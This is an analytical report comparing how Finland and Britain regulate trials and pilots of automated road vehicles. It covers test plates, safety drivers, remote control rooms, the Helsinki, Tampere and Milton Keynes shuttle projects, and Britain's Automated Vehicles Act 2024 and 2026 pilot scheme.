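The Finnish certificate is easier to get for a purpose-built shuttle than Germany's test permit. A German developer needs approval for the base vehicle before applying to the KBA, whereas a Finnish tester can apply to Traficom with an unapproved vehicle. Finland's parliament also exempted automated vehicles on test plates from most of the Vehicles Act. The rules that still apply include the general duty to be safe in traffic, responsibility for the vehicle's condition, and requirements for basic equipment such as brakes and a horn.

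Unpaid car tax could still prevent a test with nobody on board. If a vehicle is subject to the tax and nobody has paid it, the certificate holder or a representative must be inside the vehicle. An operator of converted cars would have to pay the tax before testing them empty.

### Paid trials and the exemption for public transport

Before the revision, testers could not charge for rides. The Act on Transport Services required licensed operators to use vehicles entered in the transport register for commercial use. A shuttle on test plates had no approval, so its operator could not register it. Valtioneuvosto noted that trials had therefore focused only on technology.

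The revision exempts automated vehicles on test plates from this registration requirement. Traficom instead keeps an electronic list of the vehicles that each certificate holder uses. An operator can now test whether people will pay for an automated feeder bus, and at what price, while the vehicle is still a prototype. The operator still needs a passenger transport licence. The government planned for the changes to take effect at the start of 2023, and by November of that year Jälkö was presenting them as current law.

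The same revision created an exemption permit for vehicles intended for automated public transport. Small automated buses did not fit the existing vehicle classes. They had too few places to be classed as buses, but they were not cars either because some passengers might stand. The European Commission had adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, but the government expected few manufacturers to be ready for them soon. The government presented the exemption as a transitional solution for a limited number of vehicles.

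| | Test plate certificate | Exemption for public transport |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Sections 116 and 116a | Section 17 |
| Purpose | Research and development, including paid trials | Automated public transport |
| Vehicle | Unregistered vehicle, with or without type approval | One or more individually identified vehicles |
| Area | As described in the application | Routes or areas planned in advance |
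| Maximum speed | None set in these sections | 30 km/h |
| Duration | One year, renewable | Up to four years |

The exemption suits an operator that has finished experimenting and wants to run a slow shuttle on a fixed route for several years. But it covers only the vehicle's construction, controls and equipment. A shuttle without a steering wheel could get an exemption but would still need someone who counts as its driver.

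### Where the driver may be

The Irish Times' *Self-driving buses take to roads alongside commuter traffic in Helsinki* reported in 2016 that Finnish law, unlike that of most countries, did not require vehicles on public roads to have a driver. The transport ministry (Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö) contradicts this in *Säädöshankepäätös*, a planning document from June 2025. It states that even an automated vehicle with EU type approval must still have a driver responsible for its movement on the road.

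Finland did not introduce a driver requirement between those dates. The Vienna Convention, which requires a driver, had bound the country since 1986, a year after ratification. The newspaper seems to have confused whether a vehicle needs a driver with whether the driver must sit in it. The Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto) explained in 2022 that the law did not regulate the driver's position, so the driver could legally steer from inside or outside the vehicle. In some Finnish tests of slow robotic work vehicles, the driver walked alongside and intervened only when necessary.

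The law therefore required a vehicle to have a driver but did not require the driver to be on board. This was still unusually liberal, because a tester could design a shuttle with no driver's seat and put the driver in a control room without parliament having to change the law.

Connected Automated Driving confirms that a driver outside the vehicle has all the same responsibilities as one inside. The Road Traffic Act counts anyone who drives a vehicle on a road as a road user. Under section 3, road users must follow the traffic rules and take the care that the circumstances demand to avoid danger and damage. If a shuttle runs a red light, its driver is still responsible, even if the software was controlling the vehicle or the control room is five kilometres away.

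The rule that a vehicle must have a driver becomes awkward when one person supervises several vehicles. On a strict reading, someone watching three shuttles is the driver of all three and must give each as much attention as a bus driver gives a single bus. If two shuttles have problems at the same time, that person may be unable to fulfil both duties.

The 2022 revision made the position less clear. The government wanted to allow tests without a human driver, and section 116a makes this possible because it calls for information about drivers but does not require one. The government also expected that some future test vehicles would have no remote control, in which case the company running the trial would be liable for any damage. But it left the driver's duties in the Road Traffic Act unchanged because it considered that reform too large to include. Eighteen months after the planned start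 date, Connected Automated Driving still listed a safety driver as "always required", though it accepted that the driver could be outside the vehicle.

Officials had not settled the matter either. Jälkö ended the 2023 presentation with a list of next steps, and the first was "Who is the driver?" The revision supports an application for a test with no human driver, but an operator that wants to avoid the argument will name a licensed person as the driver and give that person a way to intervene.

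Whether a driver may switch on an ADS on a public road outside tests is less doubtful than it was in March 2024. By June 2025 the ministry held that the driver of a type-approved vehicle may do so but remains responsible for what the vehicle does. That responsibility removes most of the benefit for a bus company, which would still have to employ one responsible driver for each bus.

### Hernesaari, Kivikko and the 2019 beach line

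The first trial on a public road in Finland took place in 2016. Two electric EasyMile EZ10 shuttles, each carrying up to 12 people, ran for a month in Hernesaari, in southern Helsinki. Harri Santamala of Metropolia University of Applied Sciences led the project, which followed a pilot on closed roads in neighbouring Vantaa. The shuttles could reach 40 km/h but were to average about 10 km/h, according to The Irish Times.

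Test plates gave the early trials legal permission to run. According to the government's later account, the first minibuses had no type approval and no conventional controls, and they followed fixed routes while a safety driver intervened only in exceptional situations. The government did not report how often the driver intervened, so its account is little help in judging how well the shuttles handled traffic. A trial at 10 km/h is also weak evidence of how they would perform at normal bus speeds, because a slow vehicle has far more time to stop.

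The RoboBusLine project then ran a shuttle in Kivikko, a district in the east of the city. As in Hernesaari, the vehicle had test plates and a licensed driver was legally responsible for it.

Two pilots followed in 2019. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Take a robot bus to the beach this summer in Helsinki!* (2019) describes a line that ran from Vuosaari metro station to the beaches of Aurinkolahti from June to September. At 2.5 kilometres, it was the longest route Helsinki had tested. The other shuttle ran in Kalasatama from May to November. Passengers could find both lines in the city's public transport route planner. Rides were free, and charging for them would not have been legal at the time.

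The article also states that both lines operated in real traffic "without stewards". If this means that nobody was responsible for driving, it is wrong. Valtioneuvosto, the Finnish government, stated in 2022 that every automated driving test in Finland until then had included a driver with the right licence. It drafted its bill with the help of Traficom, the agency that grants test plates, so its statement is much better informed than a short news item on a European website.

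The government's statement does not rule out a driver outside the vehicle, but this is unlikely for the 2019 buses. According to the bill, drivers were usually inside, and the exceptions were mainly the robotic work vehicles. The small buses had safety drivers, and tests of that kind had continued and gradually become part of city public transport. "Without stewards" may have meant that no separate attendant helped passengers, or the writer may have taken "driverless" too literally. In either case, the 2019 pilots are not evidence that Helsinki had already run unstaffed buses with passengers.

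### Remote supervision in Pasila

Helsinki's next pilot tested a control room. It was part of FABULOS, a European project in which public bodies bought prototypes of a complete automated bus service, with trials in five countries. Forum Virium Helsinki, the city's innovation company, coordinated the project. *The first FABULOS pilot launched in Helsinki* (Forum Virium Helsinki, 2020) reported that three vehicles began running in Pasila on 14 April 2020. One was the GACHA, a shuttle designed by the Japanese retailer Muji.

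The route looped from Pasila station to the exhibition centre and back, around a large block of offices and housing. The vehicles drove at up to 40 km/h, partly in a separate lane. The Finnish software company Sensible 4 supplied the automated driving, and Shotl, from Spain, provided an app for ordering rides. The partners planned at least 50 days of operation by 30 June.

Traficom granted the test plates and discussed the trial's requirements with the project. The remote control centre was on Traficom's premises, beside the route. This gave the agency an unusually close view of how remote supervision worked. It also meant that the authority that could revoke the plates was hosting part of the trial, which would be hard to justify for a commercial service.

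No passengers could board at first because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Traficom described the vehicles as remotely controlled, but given the government's account of where drivers usually sat, each vehicle probably had a safety driver on board for at least part of the trial. Finnish law also allowed the driver to be in the control room.

The launch figures describe only the plan, so they do not show how often the control room had to step in. They also do not show whether one person could handle all three vehicles, which is the main economic question about remote supervision. Because the vehicles carried no passengers, the pilot left much of a control room's work untested, such as responding when someone falls or blocks a door.

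The Pasila vehicles would have been too fast for the exemption permit that parliament later created, which has a limit of 30 km/h. Vehicles on test plates could still drive at 40 km/h today if Traficom accepted the risk assessment.

### Line 301 in Tampere

The clearest example of what Finnish law now permits is in Tampere, about 180 kilometres north of Helsinki. The automated buses on line 301, which runs between the Hervantajärvi tram stop and Lintuhytti, had carried a safety driver since November 2025 and began running without one on 24 June 2026. In the city's announcement, *Driverless robot bus*, Tamminen (2026) called this the first time that remotely monitored robot buses had run in a commercially implemented public transport system in Finland.

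Staff in a monitoring centre follow the buses in real time and can intervene. They have a continuous audio and video link to the passenger compartment, and passengers can use an emergency call system. Each bus carries up to 12 people at low speed on a fixed route. Passengers must stay seated and wear seat belts, which is sensible because the bus may brake hard when it detects an obstacle. They must also validate a ticket on every journey, which Helsinki's passengers did not have to do in 2019.

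Tamminen does not say which permit the buses use. Since the revision, test plates would allow paid rides, but a slow bus on a fixed route also fits the terms of the public transport exemption. If the buses run on an exemption, they need a driver like any other vehicle, so someone in the monitoring centre must fill that role. If they run on test plates, the city could also argue that the revision allows a trial with no human driver.

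The first explanation is plausible because the Tampere staff have to watch the vehicle all the time, while a German technical supervisor does not. Since they can also intervene, the Tampere staff look more like drivers outside the vehicle. However, a service with constant human attention saves less labour, unless each person can safely watch several buses.

The city based its decision on more than seven months of experience with the safety driver. That period included a winter, so it offers better evidence than a summer pilot. Tampere has no special legal position, so Helsinki could run a similar line under the same national law if it had a suitable vehicle, a route and an operator that could satisfy Traficom.

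### Bliq in Helsinki

Bliq fits sensors and computers to existing cars. Popa (2026), in *Bliq gets the green light for driverless cars in Finland*, reported that as of July 2026 the company could operate its "Bliq Driverless" vehicles on Finnish public roads. Tests were to start in Helsinki and run through the winter, with a safety driver on board for the time being. Bliq had received approval in May for fully driverless operation in Estonia and said it had about a dozen vehicles there.

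Despite the product's name, the system combines Level 2 automation with remote human supervision. At Level 2 a human is still driving, so if the safety driver were taken out of the car, the driver would be a remote human rather than the software. Finnish law can allow this because it does not say where the driver must be, but a country that requires someone on board or on site would not.

Popa does not specify which permit Bliq obtained. The Vehicles Act defines an ADS as covering only systems that control the vehicle's movement on a sustained basis. A Level 2 system arguably falls outside this definition, so the special application rules in section 116a might not apply to Bliq. It would be odd if applicants had to answer fewer formal questions about a car that depends on a remote human and a mobile connection than about a shuttle that can stop safely by itself. Traficom can still ask for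 the same information in practice, as it did before the revision.

Line 301 and Bliq's cars are both meant to run with an empty driver's seat and a person watching from elsewhere, so they look similar to a bystander. If the connection fails, a Level 4 bus must bring itself to a safe stop, but the definition of Level 2 doesn't require this. Bliq's winter tests will be more informative if the company reports how its cars behave when the remote supervisor loses the video feed.

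### The proposed act on automated vehicles

Since May 2021, the ministry has been working on a permanent solution that would let an ADS take over the driver's role outside tests (project LVM032:00/2021). *Regulating the deployment of automated vehicles in Finland* (2024), its English summary, describes the main proposals. The ministry planned to consult on a draft bill at the end of 2025, so details may have changed since that summary.

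Traficom would decide, on application, whether a vehicle counts as "self-driving" in Finland. The vehicle would need an approval showing that its ADS can, without human intervention:

1. comply with Finnish traffic rules
2. carry out the whole driving task
3. cope with every traffic situation in its operational design domain (ODD)
4. bring the vehicle to a safe state if necessary.

Traficom would enter the result in the vehicle register. A vehicle without this entry could still use the roads, but only with a responsible driver, as now.

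Every self-driving vehicle would have an "automated driving provider", a company or other organisation responsible for how it moves in traffic. Penalties would then apply to the provider instead of an individual driver. The provider would submit the application, and the register would show its name. This would answer the question Jälkö raised in 2023, at least while the ADS is driving.

The proposals allow two arrangements. In the first, a person on board, the "driver-in-readiness", can act as the driver if necessary. This role is less demanding than a safety driver's. While the ADS drives, the driver-in-readiness does not have to watch the road and is not responsible for the vehicle's behaviour, but must respond to the system's handover requests.

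In the second arrangement, the vehicle carries only passengers or goods, and a remote management centre oversees it. The minimum duties of the centre's staff, from general monitoring to contact with passengers, closely match those in the 2023 international draft. The company running the centre would need a licence from Traficom, and the centre would have to be in Finland, at least at first. Line 301 already appears to have most of these features.

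The ministry clearly distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. A person who monitors the system in order to intervene immediately, or at short notice, has control of the vehicle and is its driver. Bliq's remote supervisors would probably count as drivers under this rule, and its Level 2 cars would not qualify as self-driving. The ministry also wants clearer rules for driving non-automated vehicles remotely, such as a requirement that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. This requirement would address the risk of a lost connection.

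Germany makes a technical supervisor with an engineering qualification responsible for oversight, whereas the Finnish proposals concentrate on how the licensed company organises its control room. The Finnish approach would make it easier to employ former bus drivers, but Traficom would have to judge whether a company's staffing, training and procedures are adequate, which is harder than checking a diploma.

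The Ministry of Transport and Communications (Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö) received 46 submissions on its memorandum in spring 2024, and most supported the main proposals. The difficult points were how to identify the automated driving provider and how to arrange penalties and liability. The ministry then hoped to send a bill to parliament in autumn 2025. In June 2025 it postponed the bill to the last week of May 2026 and planned for the act to take effect in early 2027.

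It is unclear whether the government kept to the new date, and an early 2027 start is not certain. Finland joined an EU declaration on large cross-border test beds on 8 June 2026 (Valtioneuvosto, *Suomi liittyi tieliikenteen automaatiota edistävään julkilausumaan*, 2026), but this did not change the driver requirement. The bill may also need an opinion from parliament's Constitutional Law Committee. Unfinished bills lapse at a parliamentary election, so if parliament has not passed the act by the election in April 2027, the next government will have to introduce it again.

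## Milton Keynes: trials with a safety driver and the 2026 pilot scheme

Operators have run automated shuttles in Milton Keynes without a test permit, because Britain does not require one. Anyone may test an automated vehicle on any public road under ordinary traffic law, as long as a person is ready to take control. In Germany and Finland, the tester first needs a permit or certificate from a national agency. Since May 2026, companies have also been able to apply to run a service in Britain with nobody ready to take control, but they need several approvals.

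The government calls operation with a safety driver "trialling" and uses "pilot" only for operation without one. Its "self-driving vehicle pilot scheme" opened in 2026. The shuttle rides that Milton Keynes offered in March 2026 had staff on board and were outside that scheme.

### Why trials needed no new law

In 2013 the government promised to review whether the law allowed trials of driverless cars. The resulting report, the Department for Transport's *The Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2015), concluded that existing law did not prevent tests on public roads if a test driver was present and took responsibility for safe operation, the vehicle's use complied with road traffic law, and the testers had insurance. Testers did not need a certificate, a permit or a surety bond (money put up in advance against possible damage), and they could use roads anywhere in the country.

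This conclusion depends on the test driver. As long as someone supervises the vehicle and can take over, it has a driver in the ordinary legal sense, and nobody has to decide whether software can hold a driver's duties. Officials expected to revise the rules on vehicle use before vehicles could run without a test driver. They noted that manufacturers were already selling small shuttles with no driver's seat or manual controls, but that these were not approved for public roads. Approval of such designs is still an obstacle eleven years later.

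The department preferred a code of practice to regulation because a code would be quicker to establish, more flexible and less onerous for testers. It planned to adapt domestic rules to driverless technology by summer 2017 and aimed to have international rules amended by the end of 2018. Parliament passed an act on insurance for self-driving vehicles in 2018 but did not pass the wider framework until 2024, and much of that framework is still not in force. The code has therefore guided British trials for more than a decade.

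### The code of practice

The code was due in spring 2015, according to the 2015 review. The Department for Transport published it that July, according to the current version of its *Code of Practice* (November 2023).

The code is guidance and creates no legal duties of its own. It restates three conditions that already apply by law:

- a driver or operator, in or out of the vehicle, is ready, able and willing to resume control
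- the vehicle is roadworthy
- the vehicle has appropriate insurance.

The 2015 review referred to a test driver who was "present". The current code makes explicit that this person may be outside the vehicle, so British law resembles Finnish law on this point.

Ignoring the rest of the code is not in itself an offence, but it may count against a tester in court after a collision. In 2015 the Department for Transport described failure to follow the code as a clear indicator of negligence. Under the present, milder wording, failure "may be relevant to liability", and compliance does not guarantee immunity. The government can also make compliance a condition of funding. It did so for the trials in Greenwich, Milton Keynes, Coventry and Bristol, which it chose in December 2014 and supported with £19 million of public money.

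The most important document under the code is the safety case. In it, the tester describes the vehicles, the roads and the planned activity, and gives evidence that the trial is safe with the safety driver seated where they will be during the trial. It also covers the safety driver's training, the division of responsibilities between the organisations, and their discussions with the authorities. The department defines safety here as the absence of unreasonable risk and expects the amount of evidence to be proportionate to the trial.

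No agency has to approve the safety case before the trial starts. The tester should inform the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a joint unit of two government departments. The tester should also publish a shortened version of the safety case and send it to CCAV, but publication is only a recommendation. The organisers are always responsible for safety. Traficom can question a Finnish applicant's risk assessment before granting test plates, and the KBA can refuse a German applicant. In Britain the organisers largely assess their own safety case, although their insurer and funders may also want to see it.

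The Department for Transport also expects testers to:

- talk to the police, the highway authority and others responsible for the area as early as possible
- record which software version each vehicle runs, and test new versions by simulation and on closed tracks before using them on public roads
- agree with the authorities how to pause or end the trial after an incident, and rehearse the plan
- give investigators quick access to data that they can understand without complex analysis
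- report on how the vehicles perform.

The code gives councils no general power to veto a trial. The department encourages them to be pragmatic and to suggest an alternative if a proposal seems unsuitable. However, the tester needs the responsible authority's agreement to change signs or parking. Milton Keynes council has been a partner in the shuttle projects, so it has helped to plan trials that it might otherwise have questioned.

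The safety driver needs a suitable licence, suitable training and a full view of the road ahead, and must be prepared to intervene even without a prompt from the system. If the driver is in a control room, this view depends on cameras and a good data connection. The department suggests that testers consider using more than one safety driver.

The code also mentions "advanced trials", which may fall outside existing law. The department promised that its agencies would develop a process for them. The 2026 pilot scheme provides such a process for operating without a safety driver.

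### The LUTZ Pathfinder pods and the Aurrigo shuttle

The first automated vehicles in the city were the LUTZ Pathfinder pods, small two-seat electric vehicles for short trips. The 2015 review credits an early design picture to the Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, and states that tests in Milton Keynes were due that year. The first public demonstration took place in October 2016, in pedestrian areas around the railway station. It provided little evidence for the later bus pilots, because a pod moving slowly among pedestrians meets different hazards from a shuttle in a traffic lane. However, the code's recommendation to publish a shortened safety case came from the Catapult's research.

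The next vehicle was a real shuttle built by the British company Aurrigo. It came to Milton Keynes as part of LivingLAPT, a European research project led by University College London (UCL). Milton Keynes City Council's *Milton Keynes to host major self-driving vehicle trial* lists earlier trials in six other towns and cities, including Prague, Helmond in the Netherlands and Hasselt in Belgium. The shuttle used seven cameras and five lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. An operator on board could take control at any time, which met the code's first condition.

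Future Transport News' *UK autonomous shuttle trial launches in Milton Keynes* describes a 25-minute loop connecting Santander's head office at Unity Place with the centre:mk shopping centre, the Theatre District and Station Square. The shuttle could carry up to 15 people. UCL wanted to reduce the need for safety drivers on board and had studied the workload of people who operate vehicles from a control room. Both accounts date from around the launch in late 2023 and describe what the partners planned, so they cannot show how often the operator had to take over.

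### StreetCAV and its delays

Milton Keynes City Council led the StreetCAV project with Smart City Consultancy, a local firm. It used shuttles from Ohmio, a New Zealand company that put its British headquarters in Milton Keynes. In 2023 the partners won almost £2 million in grants, which the council announced in *Self-driving shuttles coming to Milton Keynes*. They hoped to carry passengers from October 2024.

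The start date then slipped repeatedly. In early November 2024, Gopal (2024), in *Driverless bus trial to operate in Milton Keynes*, expected operations to begin in December. Highways News' *Ohmio's Milton Keynes driverless pod service gets public launch* put the first public rides, between the station and the shopping centre, early in the new year. When the team began mapping the streets between Unity Place and Midsummer Place, Milton Keynes City Council said in *Mapping begins ahead of autonomous shuttle trials* that free rides could begin "as early as February".

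By April 2025 the shuttles were "in service on the streets" with a trained safety operator on board, according to euRobotics' *All OK in MK UK for AV trial* (2025). It is unclear whether this meant regular public rides, because the article otherwise follows the council's announcement closely and a shuttle driving around the city centre without passengers could also be described as in service. Later in 2025 the council announced a follow-up project, StreetCAV Plus, and still expected its trial to launch "in the coming months". Milton Keynes City Council's *Milton Keynes Bus Programme 2026 Programme Report* (2026) records that more than 250 people attended a council bus event in September 2025 that included a "driverless bus experience". That figure covers everyone at the event, including those who came for the vintage Routemaster, not just passengers.

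Britain does not issue test permits, so none of these delays came from waiting for one. They reflect the work that a light legal regime leaves to the project team, which had to map the route, set up a control room and install the data connections before it could offer a service.

### StreetCAV Plus and the rides of March 2026

StreetCAV Plus extended the route from the station to Hotel La Tour in the city centre so that researchers could observe the shuttles in more varied traffic. Milton Keynes City Council describes the plans in *Plans approved to extend self-driving shuttle trials in city centre*. Zenzic, which helps to run the government's funding programme, says in *StreetCAV Plus* that the project's legal aim is to safely remove the "onboard user-in-charge" under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The term fits badly because the Milton Keynes shuttles carried a safety driver, who has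 to watch the road. In the Act, a user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who could drive but does not have to watch the road while the automated driving system (ADS) is on.

Public rides ran in March 2026, ending on the 26th, seventeen months after the date the council had first hoped for. They are the best-documented operation of the Ohmio shuttles in the city. Two passengers published accounts. Airside International's *Ohmio LIFT* describes a fixed loop in live traffic and a shuttle with eight seats, a joystick for the safety driver and a screen that showed what the lidar detected. All passengers had to wear seat belts, and the reporter understood why when the shuttle stopped sharply on the approach to a roundabout to let another vehicle pass.

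The other account, Brennan (2026), in *Innovation as a Tool for Integration*, is enthusiastic. Brennan, writing for the regional transport body England's Economic Heartland, booked a return trip from the station to the shopping centre, and staff did not need to intervene. But Brennan also reports that Ohmio's staff stepped in when necessary in the trials, "for example, at signalised junctions". These interventions are more informative than one smooth ride, because traffic lights are an ordinary part of city driving. Without a count of interventions per mile, nobody outside the project can tell how close the shuttles came to driving the route by themselves.

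Published figures for the vehicle differ. The council says the shuttles are designed for speeds below 15 mph (24 km/h), while Airside International gives a maximum of 25 mph (40 km/h). *Autonomous bus wins at Self-Driving Industry Awards* (Halford, 2024) gives a capacity of up to 20 people. This higher figure probably includes standing passengers, who could not travel in Milton Keynes because everyone had to wear a seat belt.

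The council's announcements mention no exemption from the vehicle rules. A shuttle that the safety driver controls with a joystick may well have needed one, because the ordinary rules are written for more conventional vehicles. This would have been a vehicle special order (VSO), which is made under section 44 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 and exempts a vehicle from stated legal requirements, subject to conditions. VSOs existed long before the 2026 pilot scheme, and a vehicle with a safety driver can have one.

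The control room was the main technical advance over the LivingLAPT trial. Staff watched the shuttles on several screens and could talk to passengers by intercom and drive the vehicles remotely. They told the reporter that events on the road appeared on the screens after a delay, known as latency. The Wi-Fi did not always carry data fast enough for a precise live view. Ian Pulford, a director of both Ohmio UK and Smart City Consultancy, suggested 5G radios on street furniture, a reserved share of BT's network or a private network.

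In Ohmio's second British project, in Solihull, three shuttles started running in March 2024, and the service was due to cover a full 7 km route from 5 February 2026, according to Birmingham Business Park (2026). The route links Birmingham International station with the National Exhibition Centre and the business park. The same national rules allow trials in both Solihull and Milton Keynes. Evidence from Solihull can support Ohmio's general claims about the vehicle, but it cannot replace tests at the particular junctions in Milton Keynes.

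In July 2026 the council began looking for suppliers of a booking app for another shuttle pilot, planned for a local technology festival. Milton Keynes City Council's *Milton Keynes Tech Week* (2026) gives the festival's dates as 12 to 16 October. The council's *Passenger Transport Booking App* (2026) is a notice to test the market before any contract, so it shows that the council planned to run the shuttles, but it is not evidence that they ran.

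### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act after a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Once the full Act applies, the government will authorise vehicles as self-driving and make a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. A licensed operator will have to oversee any vehicle that can make a journey without a user-in-charge. The Act also covers criminal liability, the investigation of incidents and misleading marketing. Part 5 creates the automated passenger services (APS) permit, which replaces taxi, private hire and bus licensing for an automated service.

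The government brought Part 5 into force early, on 15 May 2026, and intends to start the remaining provisions in late 2027. Until then it cannot authorise a vehicle under the new Act, so the 2026 pilot scheme relies on older legislation. A VSO makes the vehicle's use lawful, and a listing under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 recognises that it can drive itself. *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Day, calls this a "multi-layered" pathway.

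The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) set out the procedure on 31 March 2026. The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) assesses vehicles, and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses operators and passenger services.

| Step | Who deals with it | What the applicant has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Early talks | VCA, DVSA and CCAV | Outline of the vehicle, the ADS, the organisations involved and the commercial plan |
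| Vehicle approval | VCA advises on the route | Compliance with the technical rules for registration |
| VSO | VCA, for the Secretary of State | Reasons for each exemption, a safety case and a capable operator |
| Listing | Secretary of State | A vehicle that can safely and lawfully drive itself |
| APS permit, if the service carries passengers | DVSA, for the Secretary of State | A fit and financially sound operator, passenger safety and any local consent required |

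### From early talks to vehicle approval

The department expects substantial discussions before a company applies. In the application, the company describes the purpose and dates of the service, the area, each vehicle, and the ADS with its operational design domain (ODD). It also explains how it will maintain the vehicles and what its control-room staff will do. Officials first check whether the application is complete, and may ask for a demonstration before they accept it for full assessment.

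A vehicle needs approval before its keeper can register it, unless it is registered as a prototype for restricted purposes. The company can seek type approval for a model or individual approval for a single vehicle. A conventional car with added sensors has an advantage because it comes with a driver's seat, a steering wheel and pedals. The department considers vehicles designed only for self-driving, without a driver's seat or manual controls, unlikely to pass under the current rules.

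A VSO can exempt a vehicle from rules on its construction or use, but it does not solve this problem by itself because the guidance treats approval and registration as separate requirements. Purpose-built shuttles are therefore at a disadvantage compared with converted cars, even if their software drives equally well.

### The vehicle special order

The department expects every driverless vehicle in the 2026 pilot scheme to need an exemption from regulation 107 of the Road Vehicles (Construction and Use) Regulations 1986, which concerns leaving a motor vehicle unattended. To get it, the applicant must meet requirements for the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator. Nearly all of the safety assessment is therefore part of the exemption process, which lets the government assess driverless operation before the new Act fully applies.

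Assessment of the ADS has three parts:

1. **Audit.** Assessors examine how the company develops and manages the system, including whether its simulations are credible.
2. **Safety case assessment.** They examine the company's claims and the evidence for them, including results from test scenarios.
3. **Confirmatory testing.** They spot-check the evidence with tests on real roads, on tracks and in simulation.

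A company might use simulation to argue that its shuttle gives way correctly at roundabouts. In the audit, it has to show that the simulator represents roundabouts realistically. Assessors then review the results and the types of roundabout they cover. Finally, a spot check might test the shuttle at a real roundabout with a car approaching faster than expected. Only a few spot checks are possible, so the assessment relies mainly on the audit and the review of the simulation results.

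DVSA assesses the operator first on paper and then at its premises. The operator must be able to detect problems with the vehicle or its passengers during a journey, maintain the vehicles properly, carry sufficient insurance and protect its systems from attack. It also needs an incident plan that explains, for example, how firefighters can enter the vehicle and stop it from moving off, and how stranded passengers will reach their destination.

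Control-room staff may only advise the ADS. The operator must prove that the connection is fast and reliable enough for this and must have a procedure for when it fails. Unlike in Germany, the supervisor does not need a technical diploma. The operator assesses the risks of every role and shows that its staff have suitable training, working hours and background checks. If a person's health matters to safe operation, a doctor registered in Britain must confirm that they are fit for the work.

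The Secretary of State decides whether to issue a VSO. The order lists the permitted vehicles by chassis or registration number, whereas a German operating permit can cover a whole model. It also sets limits and conditions for the service, including a duty to report occurrences. The company must tell VCA in advance about certain changes to hardware or software, and the two agree case by case which changes require notice. The German rules are stricter and require approval for every modification. If the company breaks the conditions, the government can revoke the VSO.

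### Listing as a self-driving vehicle

Assessors who are satisfied with a VSO application also recommend the vehicle for listing under section 1 of the 2018 Act. For it to be listed, the Secretary of State must consider that the vehicle can safely drive itself in at least some circumstances and may lawfully do so somewhere on British roads. A vehicle "drives itself" only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

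The VSO and the listing depend on each other in practice. Without the VSO's exemption from regulation 107, an unattended shuttle would probably be unlawful, so it could not meet the second condition for listing. Once the shuttle is listed, its registration record can show it as self-driving, and the insurer takes on the special liability that the 2018 Act created.

DVSA can assess the APS permit at the same time. Permits issued before full implementation will probably last no more than 12 to 18 months, which is long enough for a pilot but gives a company little time to recover the cost of a control room.

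### What "competent and careful" means

The Department for Transport requires the ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That is a higher standard than the average motorist, because average accident figures include drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Pulford told Airside International that Ohmio would have to prove its vehicle safer than a "normal driver", which, taken literally, would be an easier test than the one in the guidance.

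The department sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum number of collisions per million miles. Such a threshold would be nearly useless for a shuttle. A vehicle that averages 10 mph for eight hours every day covers about 29,000 miles a year. A good human driver might well drive that far without a collision, so a collision-free year would not distinguish a safe ADS from a moderately unsafe one.

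Assessors therefore judge the standard through the safety case, using the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems as a benchmark. They also draw on two engineering standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 (apparently misprinted in the guidance as ISO 21488) covers dangers that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as software that fails to recognise a pedestrian in a rain cape even though the camera image is clear. If a listed method does not suit a vehicle, the applicant may propose another and explain why it is equivalent.

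This approach lets VCA assess a slow shuttle and a city taxi by the same principle without requiring the same tests, but it leaves much to judgement. German law sets some numerical limits, such as the three-second margin for giving way. A British applicant has fewer specific limits to work to, and outsiders have little to check the result against unless the safety case becomes public.

Evidence from elsewhere is a particular difficulty. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (October 2026) questioned whether safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complicated road network. The objection is reasonable, but foreign evidence still has some value. Results from another city can show that a system detects cyclists reliably. They are much less useful for judging how it handles British roundabouts, so the applicant has to supply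 that evidence separately.

### Could a Milton Keynes shuttle qualify?

The shuttle that carried passengers in March 2026 could not have joined the 2026 pilot scheme as it then operated. Staff took over at some junctions with traffic lights, but the scheme requires the ADS to perform the whole driving task without anyone controlling or monitoring it. The department excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver while the ADS is on, whether that person is on board or in the control room. Calling the safety driver an attendant would not make the shuttle eligible if it still relied on that person to stop it.

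Ohmio could improve how the shuttle handles traffic lights, possibly with signals sent directly from the lights to the vehicle, and show what happens if that link fails. Or it could limit the ODD to a route without signalised junctions. This is legally simpler but might produce a route that few people want to use, since the useful destinations are the station and the shopping centre.

Control-room staff could drive the shuttles remotely in March, but under the 2026 pilot scheme they may only give advice. Ohmio might keep remote driving to recover a broken-down shuttle after the ADS has switched off, a use the guidance does not clearly address. It could not rely on a remote driver to take over from the ADS in a dangerous traffic situation. The connection problems would still matter if staff only gave advice, because applicants must document latency, bandwidth and coverage.

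Vehicle approval may be harder to fix than the software. The department's warning concerns vehicles without a driver's seat or manual controls, and the Ohmio shuttle has a joystick. VCA would have to decide whether a joystick counts as manual controls. If it does not, the company could fit more conventional controls, wait for new approval rules or try to use prototype registration, which has restrictions. Adding a driver's seat would take up scarce space in an eight-seat shuttle.

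The code of practice allows the safety driver to be outside the vehicle, so the project could also take the safety driver off the bus by having a licensed person in the control room watch the shuttle continuously and take over when necessary. This arrangement would depend on remote driving. It would need neither a listing nor proof that the ADS can manage alone, and the intervention at traffic lights would be acceptable. But the remote safety driver would have to see the whole road ahead without significant delay, and the Wi-Fi in March 2026 could not guarantee that. As in Finland, having one remote driver per shuttle would also save little labour.

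Pulford expected permission to remove the safety drivers after legal changes in late 2026 or early 2027. That date matches neither stage of the reform, as the 2026 pilot scheme has been open since May 2026 and the rest of the Act is due in late 2027. Pulford also named unfinished work on the connection to the vehicle and on helping disabled passengers to board, so the project was not waiting only for a change in the law.

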